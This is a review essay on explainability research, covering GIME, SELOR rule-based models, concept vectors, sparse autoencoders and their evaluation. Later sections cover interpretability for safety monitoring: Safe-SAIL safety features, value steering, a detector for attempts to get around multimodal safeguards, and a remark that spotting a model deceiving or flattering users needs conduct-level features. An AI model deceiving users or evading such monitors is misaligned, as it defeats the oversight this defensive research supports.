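Reading a diagram for every sentence is impractical when there are thousands of sentences. In *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021) presented GIME, a method that summarises a model with a limited number of explanations. A user supplies a dataset, a trained model $f$ and the number of explanations, $K$. GIME returns $K$ simple linear models, $g_k(x)=\theta_k^{T}x$, and the region in which each one applies. The weights $\theta_k$ show how much each feature matters in that region.

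GIME builds on LIME, a popular method that makes small changes to one example, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results. GIME fits its linear models to whole groups. It starts by clustering the examples, then alternates between improving the explanations for the current regions and improving the regions for the current explanations. The probability that explanation $k$ applies to $x$ is

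$$p(k|x)=\frac{\exp(\tau\phi_k^{T}x/\lVert x\rVert)}{\sum_j\exp(\tau\phi_j^{T}x/\lVert x\rVert)}.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is a direction that characterises the region, and $\tau$ sets how sharp the region's boundary is. The features with large entries in $\phi_k$ are the ones that define the region.

Limited to four groups, GIME explained a model of car fuel economy by dividing the cars into American cars with many cylinders, American cars with few, Japanese cars and European cars. The number of cylinders affected the predictions for Japanese cars and for American cars with many cylinders, but hardly mattered for the other two groups. A single linear explanation would have averaged out these differences.

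Across six datasets, GIME's explanations matched the models better than those of five rival methods. On film reviews, they gave the same label as BERT 77.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the best rival, but still disagreed with it in more than a fifth of cases. In a user study, five people each used the explanations to predict the model's output for five reviews. They were right 84% of the time with GIME and 76% with the best alternative, a difference of two answers out of 25.

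### Xie's argument against post-hoc explanation

All these explanations are post-hoc. In the 2022 slides *Responsible AI Research at Microsoft Research Asia*, Xing Xie argues that such explanations are "always an approximation", so people can't fully trust them, and that they offer no systematic way to control the model directly. A user who dislikes the explanation has to retrain the model without knowing whether that will help. This is partly a criticism of Xie's own work, since Xie co-wrote the 2019 measure and GIME.

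"Always" is too strong, since a linear model's weights explain it exactly. But for networks like BERT, the evidence supports Xie. The 2019 measure replaces an unknown distribution with a Gaussian, and GIME's lines often don't match the model. The point about control also applies to DeepNLPVis, whose users had to edit training data or add parts to the network.

Xie's proposed answer is SELOR, which Lee, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*. It turns an existing network into a self-explaining model that predicts through short rules such as "awesome AND tasty ⇒ positive".

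### Predicting through rules

SELOR keeps BERT's hidden layers but replaces the final layer with a generator that picks up to four words from the review. These words, joined by AND, form the condition $\alpha$ of a rule. A separate network then estimates the probability of each class $y$ from the rule alone:

$$p(y|x)=\sum_{\alpha}p(y|\alpha)\,p(\alpha|x).$$

In practice SELOR samples one rule for each review. To say how reliable a rule is, Lee and colleagues start from the training reviews that satisfy it:

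$$p(y|\alpha)\approx\frac{n_{\alpha,y}+\beta}{n_\alpha+m\beta},$$

where $n_\alpha$ is the number of these reviews, $n_{\alpha,y}$ is how many of them belong to class $y$, $m$ is the number of classes and $\beta$ is a learned constant. With two classes and $\beta=1$, a rule that is right for 90 reviews out of 100 gets a confidence of 89%, while one that is right for 9 out of 10 gets 83%. Four slots and 5,000 candidate words allow 625 trillion sequences, far too many to count, so the second network learns the estimate from 10,000 sampled rules of each length.

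The aim is high human precision, which Lee and colleagues define as the degree to which people agree with a model's reasons. The rule "awesome ⇒ positive" has high human precision. The rule "is, an ⇒ positive" is just as easy to read, but people would not accept it as a reason.

SELOR lost almost no accuracy. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure for classifiers scored here out of 100, averaged 77.97 across the tests, against 77.98 for the original networks. It did worse with BERT at detecting clickbait (60.31 against 62.27), but better at predicting from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000. It was also more robust when Lee and colleagues corrupted over a tenth of the training labels, presumably because one mislabelled review has little effect on a rule's record across the dataset.

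In the main user study, nine native English speakers judged explanations for 50 Yelp reviews and 50 income predictions. The table shows how often they considered an explanation a good reason for the prediction. LIME and Anchor are post-hoc methods, and RCN and SENN are self-explaining models.

| Method | Yelp reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| SELOR | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| LIME | 89.8% | 42.7% |
| Anchor | 84.4% | 52.7% |
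| RCN | 64.0% | 60.9% |
| SENN | 34.4% | 46.0% |

SELOR's lead over LIME is modest for reviews and large for incomes. But participants disagreed widely about the alternatives to SELOR on incomes, with one approving of 88% of LIME's explanations and another of 2%. The study also hid LIME's scores to show every method as a plain list, which removed some of the information LIME normally gives. In a separate study, three people tried to guess the model's predictions from the explanations. Their guesses agreed with the predictions at a level of 73 for SELOR and 54 for SENN, on a scale up to 100.

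A faithful explanation can still have low human precision if the classifier relies on words like "is" and "an". LIME's low ratings may therefore partly reflect bad reasoning by the original network, a possibility Lee and colleagues raise themselves.

### Whether rules answer the argument

SELOR's explanations are less of an approximation than those of post-hoc methods, because its prediction depends on the review only through the rule. But the rule doesn't show why the network chose it, and ADAC's paths have the same limit. If a review contains "awesome", "tasty", "awful" and "rude", both "awesome AND tasty" and "awful AND rude" apply, and BERT's hidden state determines which one the generator selects. The network could in effect classify the review as negative first and then select words that fit that label.

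Lee and colleagues' own results suggest that most of RCN's accuracy comes from this choice. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored only 73.03 out of 100 on Yelp (using F1, another standard measure). RCN takes its rules from a random forest but uses a neural network to choose among them, and it scored 97.36. The rules may be equally readable in both cases, but nobody can read how the network chooses them.

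Unlike the post-hoc methods, SELOR lets users control which words its rules can use. Lee and colleagues noticed that "vegas" often appeared in rules for positive reviews, and they removed it from the list of allowed words without retraining. This changed the explanations of 169 reviews. Some now used better words, such as "worth", but others used "las" instead, and at least one correct prediction became wrong. BERT still reads the whole review, so "vegas" can still influence which other words the generator picks. One could measure this influence by deleting the word from the review itself and comparing the results.

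SELOR has other limits. When Lee and colleagues trained it five times, only 71% of its explanations were identical, although 90% of the words were shared. The rule "awesome AND tasty" covers only 0.37% of reviews, so a reader would need very many rules to understand the whole model. However, SELOR is fast, taking about 0.06 seconds to explain a Yelp review, compared with 55 seconds for LIME.

Language models can now produce explanations without any special architecture. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four of them to pick out the words that justified their answers. The overlap with the words people chose depended heavily on text length and task difficulty. Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness separately, which is necessary because a model may not have relied on the words it picks.

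Rules can also be used in prompts. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a method that learns rules written in ordinary language. One predicts that a conference will reject a paper if its reviewers complain of limited novelty or missing comparisons, unless none of them recommends rejection and the faults are fixable. Such a rule covers far more cases than "awesome AND tasty", and a person can edit it directly. But while a program can check whether a review contains "awesome", a language model has to judge whether a fault is "fixable", and the rule doesn't explain how the model decides.

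## Finding safety concepts inside large language models

SELOR's rules and feature attribution scores both refer to words in the input. If someone asks a chatbot how to get into a locked car without the key, an attribution might highlight "locked", but this doesn't show whether the model represented the question as one about theft or about lost keys. Since 2024, Wang's group at Renmin has looked for such distinctions in the hidden states of large language models. In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Xu, Huang and colleagues reported that harmful and harmless requests are separable inside models trained to be safe, but that the models' safeguards are fragile.

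### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A concept vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that represents an idea people can name. The group's method for finding one comes from TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. A researcher collects texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, runs them through the model, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of hidden states apart. The classifier computes $v^Th+b$, where $h$ is the hidden state and the learned weights $v$ are the concept vector. The method is supervised, so a person has to choose the concept and supply the examples.

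A sparse autoencoder finds its own candidates. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a few active features out of a large set, then tries to rebuild the original from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h+b_E),\qquad \hat h=W_D f+b_D.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, which switches those features off. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

so the network has to rebuild the state accurately while keeping its features mostly inactive. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and separately a team at Anthropic, applied the technique to language models in 2023. Their motive was that single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

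### One definition and a way to remove a concept

Wang's group then asked how to tell a good concept from a bad one. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) define a concept as an activation function $a(h)$, which takes a hidden state $h$ and returns a number that is positive when the concept is present. The function is $v^Th+b$ for TCAV, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v^Th+b)$ for an autoencoder feature, and one entry of $h$ for a single neuron. This shared definition lets researchers test all three in the same way.

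To measure faithfulness, Li and colleagues remove the concept from the hidden state and record how much the model's output changes. Setting the whole state to zero would remove the concept along with everything else, so they look for the nearest state $h'$ at which the activation is zero. If $a(h)=v^Th$, the shortest route to zero runs along $v$, and the answer is

$$h'=h-\frac{v^Th}{v^Tv}\,v.$$

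If $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(1,0)$, then $v^Th=3$ and $v^Tv=1$, so $h'=(3,4)-3(1,0)=(0,4)$. This sets the first number, which carried the whole concept, to zero and leaves the second unchanged. If $v$ were $(1,1)$, both numbers would carry the concept, and the same formula would give $(-0.5,\,0.5)$. For an autoencoder feature, $v^Th+b$ replaces $v^Th$ when the feature is active, and $h$ stays the same when it is inactive.

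The model then finishes its computation from $h'$. Li and colleagues compare the two outputs in several ways, such as by measuring the change in the whole distribution over possible next words or in the score of the word the model originally scored highest. They also test a smaller change, moving the state a tiny distance along $v$. Together, these tests give seven measures of faithfulness.

All seven measure how much a direction influences the output, but a user also needs to know whether the direction is labelled correctly. The calculations don't use the concept's name, so a "violence" vector mislabelled as "cookery" would get the same score even though the explanation would be false.

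### Which measures can be trusted

For readability, Li and colleagues collect the words that activate a concept most, along with the surrounding words that contribute to the activation, and measure how similar they are to each other. They do the same for the words that the concept makes the model more likely to produce. Two of their measures count how often words occur together. Two others compare embeddings, and the more successful of these uses the cosine

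$$\frac{e(x)\cdot e(y)}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(y)\rVert},$$

which is close to 1 when the embeddings of $x$ and $y$ point the same way. One autoencoder feature responded to "north", "west", "southern" and similar words. A passage often names only one direction, so a co-occurrence measure ranked this feature 172nd out of 200 for readability, whereas the cosine measure ranked it first.

The main experiment used the third layer of Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters. Li and colleagues randomly selected 100 neurons and 100 autoencoder features and computed the measures on 327,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), divided into ten batches. Three people from their institution rated the readability of all 200 concepts from 1 to 5. The raters agreed well, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.77 for input words and 0.75 for output words. A Kendall correlation is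 1 when two people rank the concepts in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

Li and colleagues first checked whether each measure was consistent, and four failed. To pass, a measure needed a correlation of at least 0.9 between two runs and a score of at least 0.9 for agreement between batches.

| Rejected measure | What it computes | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Score | How well GPT-4 can guess a concept's activations from a description it wrote | Repeated runs |
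| GRAD-Loss | How a tiny push along the concept changes the model's prediction error | Different batches |
| IN-UCI | How often input words occur together, relative to chance | Different batches |
| IN-UMass | How often one input word occurs, given that another does | Different batches |

LLM-Score failed on consistency but correlated with human ratings of input words about as well as the cosine measure did. Its Kendall correlation was 0.54, against 0.56 for the cosine measure, and on another common measure of correlation it scored 0.70 against 0.68. Averaging several runs would probably have made LLM-Score steadier, but each concept already cost about a dollar. The cosine measure is hardly more accurate, but it is a good choice for sorting thousands of concepts because it is cheap and repeatable.

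Among the remaining measures, the correlation between faithfulness and readability was only 0.0 to 0.3. Li and colleagues had expected this, since the two sets of measures are meant to capture different things. The faithfulness measures correlated only moderately with one another, at around 0.5. For anyone choosing features to monitor, this means a clear theme is little evidence that a feature has much effect on the output. The pattern held in two other layers of Pythia and in GPT-2 small, which is also tiny by current standards.

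### Supervised concepts, autoencoder features and neurons

Li and colleagues then added a supervised concept, trained to separate harmful questions from random text. On the measures they compared, it beat the average autoencoder feature, which beat the average neuron. The supervised concept's strongest input words included "fraudulent", "violence" and "stealing", and it made words such as "illegal" and "conspiracy" more likely in the output. One of the weaker autoencoder features grouped "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician".

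The top ranking means less than it seems, because Li and colleagues compared one concept, chosen by people for its clear theme, with averages over 100 random ones. The compass feature might well have been as readable. The harmless examples were random text, which differs from harmful questions in more than harm, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise questions. A fairer comparison would use many supervised concepts and take the harmless examples from ordinary questions.

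Neurons' last-place ranking is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata had started the 2023 OpenAI project whose method Li and colleagues used for neurons. By its most generous measure, that project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job in Qwen3-32B, a model with over 400 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

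Both results could be correct, since the models are so different. How readability is measured also matters. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose apparently unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat". Words that precede "boat" may have little in common, so a test based on the similarity of input words would give such a neuron a low score even though its function is easy to describe.

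Other recent work also favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes as few neurons as autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

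Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, explaining a prediction may take many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% versus 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons.

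The comparison most relevant to safety work is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. The first result supports the 2024 finding that supervision helps when someone already knows what to look for. The advantage of autoencoder features over neurons looks much less secure and may not hold in a large current model.

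### Readable features and useful ones

People also want to use features to change what a model does. Steering does this by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model generates text. In an illustration from *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model's stated favourite food changes from mango to cake when the researchers turn up a "cake" feature. The paper's first author is Xu Wang of the University of Hong Kong, not Xiting Wang.

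This team trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and scored each autoencoder for readability and steering. For readability, a language model described features from examples and then predicted which new texts would activate them. For steering, a language model judged whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The Kendall correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which roughly means that in a random pair of autoencoders, the more readable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

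Many features barely steer the model, which might have hidden a stronger link between readability and steering. The team therefore selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next word. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.52% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with readability fell to about zero. The team compared whole autoencoders, whereas Li and colleagues compared individual concepts, and it tested adding features instead of removing them. Both studies found weak links, so choosing features by readability alone is hard to defend.

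### Safe-SAIL

A supervised "harm" vector gives one number for a text, which can raise an alarm but doesn't distinguish a bomb threat from pornography. Sparse autoencoders could make finer distinctions, but safety topics are rare in ordinary text, so an autoencoder trained to rebuild average hidden states gains little from reserving a feature for a particular terrorist group, for example. Autoencoders with different settings may therefore differ greatly in how many useful safety features they contain. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026), with Wang as last author, present Safe-SAIL, a framework for choosing among these autoencoders and explaining their features.

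Before any features are explained, Safe-SAIL's selection step scores each autoencoder on how well its features are likely to capture the safety domain. Selecting first saves work because explaining features takes the most resources. In the usual procedure, which LLM-Score is based on, a language model reads examples, writes a description of the feature and then uses the description to predict how active the feature is on each token of other texts. Accurate predictions indicate a good description. The selection score is calculated without this evidence, so a mistake there could discard an autoencoder whose features would have turned out to be clear.

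To reduce the cost further, Safe-SAIL makes the guesses for segments of text instead of single tokens. Weng and colleagues put the saving at 55%. At the dollar per concept that the 2024 team paid, explaining 1,758 features would cost $1,758, and a 55% saving would reduce that to about $790. The saving in dollars could be much larger, since finding the relevant features means examining many irrelevant ones. However, using segments makes the check coarser, because a description could correctly predict that a feature is active somewhere in a sentence about a shooting without showing whether it responds to the weapon, the victim or the place.

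The group used the framework to train a set of autoencoders and produce readable explanations for 1,758 safety-related features in the domains of pornography, politics, violence and terror. It also studied how models encode risky entities and concepts across their layers. The group released the models, explanations and tools publicly, so other researchers can check individual explanations. This is useful because an average score may hide many poor explanations.

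The four domains suit a system that filters content, but they leave out familiar risks such as fraud, self-harm, invasion of privacy, hacking and discrimination. They also describe what a text is about, not what the model is doing. A feature for violence may be active on both a threat and a newspaper's report of an attack, and a feature for politics may respond to an ordinary question about an election. Detecting whether a model is deceiving or flattering its user would require features for the model's own conduct, since a deceptive answer might contain nothing pornographic, political or violent.

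### Steering values and detecting attacks

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) aim to change a model's behavior with Controlled Value Vector Activation (ConVA), which looks for vectors that represent ten basic human values and adjusts hidden states along them. The method controls for context when it identifies a vector. Otherwise, if all the examples of "security" mentioned locks and the counterexamples didn't, the vector might represent locks instead. A gate keeps the intervention as small as possible. In their tests, ConVA had the highest success rate at controlling the ten values, without harming performance or fluency, and it maintained the chosen value even when a prompt pushed against it. This helps against malicious users, but it would also make a badly chosen value hard for a well-meaning user to override.

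Learning to Detect, which Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented at EMNLP, flags attempts to get around the safeguards of models that read both images and text. Detectors trained on known attacks often miss new ones, so this one trains on no attacks. Classifiers built on safety concept vectors first score the hidden states at each layer. An autoencoder then turns the pattern of scores into a single number that shows how abnormal it is. Across a range of unseen attacks on several models, the method was more accurate and more efficient than the methods it was compared with. An abnormal pattern isn't necessarily an attack, so its practical value would depend on how often it flags unusual but innocent requests.

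### Links to the earlier work

The 2024 evaluation study by Li and colleagues provides the clearest written evidence of continuity. They cite the 2019 information measure as an attribution method, and they also cite DeepNLPVis, SELOR and the recommender with a concept hierarchy. They explain their change of direction by saying that attribution shows "where" a model looks rather than "what" it comprehends, a distinction they credit to a 2022 paper by Julien Colin and colleagues.

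The 2024 study's readability measures come from topic coherence, which text-mining researchers developed to estimate whether people would understand a topic extracted by a program. Wang had worked on topics since the 2013 trees and TopicPanorama, and would have known the problem well. But the study cites other researchers' work on coherence and none of Wang's topic tools, so the measures come from the same field as those tools without being derived from them.

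The psychological link is better documented. Psychologists would call the consistency checks tests of reliability, and the comparisons with human ratings and between measures tests of validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers intend. At Microsoft's 2022 workshop, Wang chaired a session in which David Stillwell discussed predicting personality from video interviews and Fang Luo described testing the reliability and validity of a game that measures creativity. Both co-authored a 2023 paper with Wang on evaluating AI with psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. The 2024 study cites that paper, but it also cites Ziang Xiao and colleagues, who had already applied measurement theory to the evaluation of generated text, so the workshop was not the only possible source of the idea.

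Researchers outside Wang's group developed the tools for finding concepts. Kim and colleagues published concept activation vectors a year before the 2019 information measure, which did not use them in its concept step. In 2024, Wang's group added a common definition and a way to test the measures. Its later papers applied the borrowed tools to safety and values.
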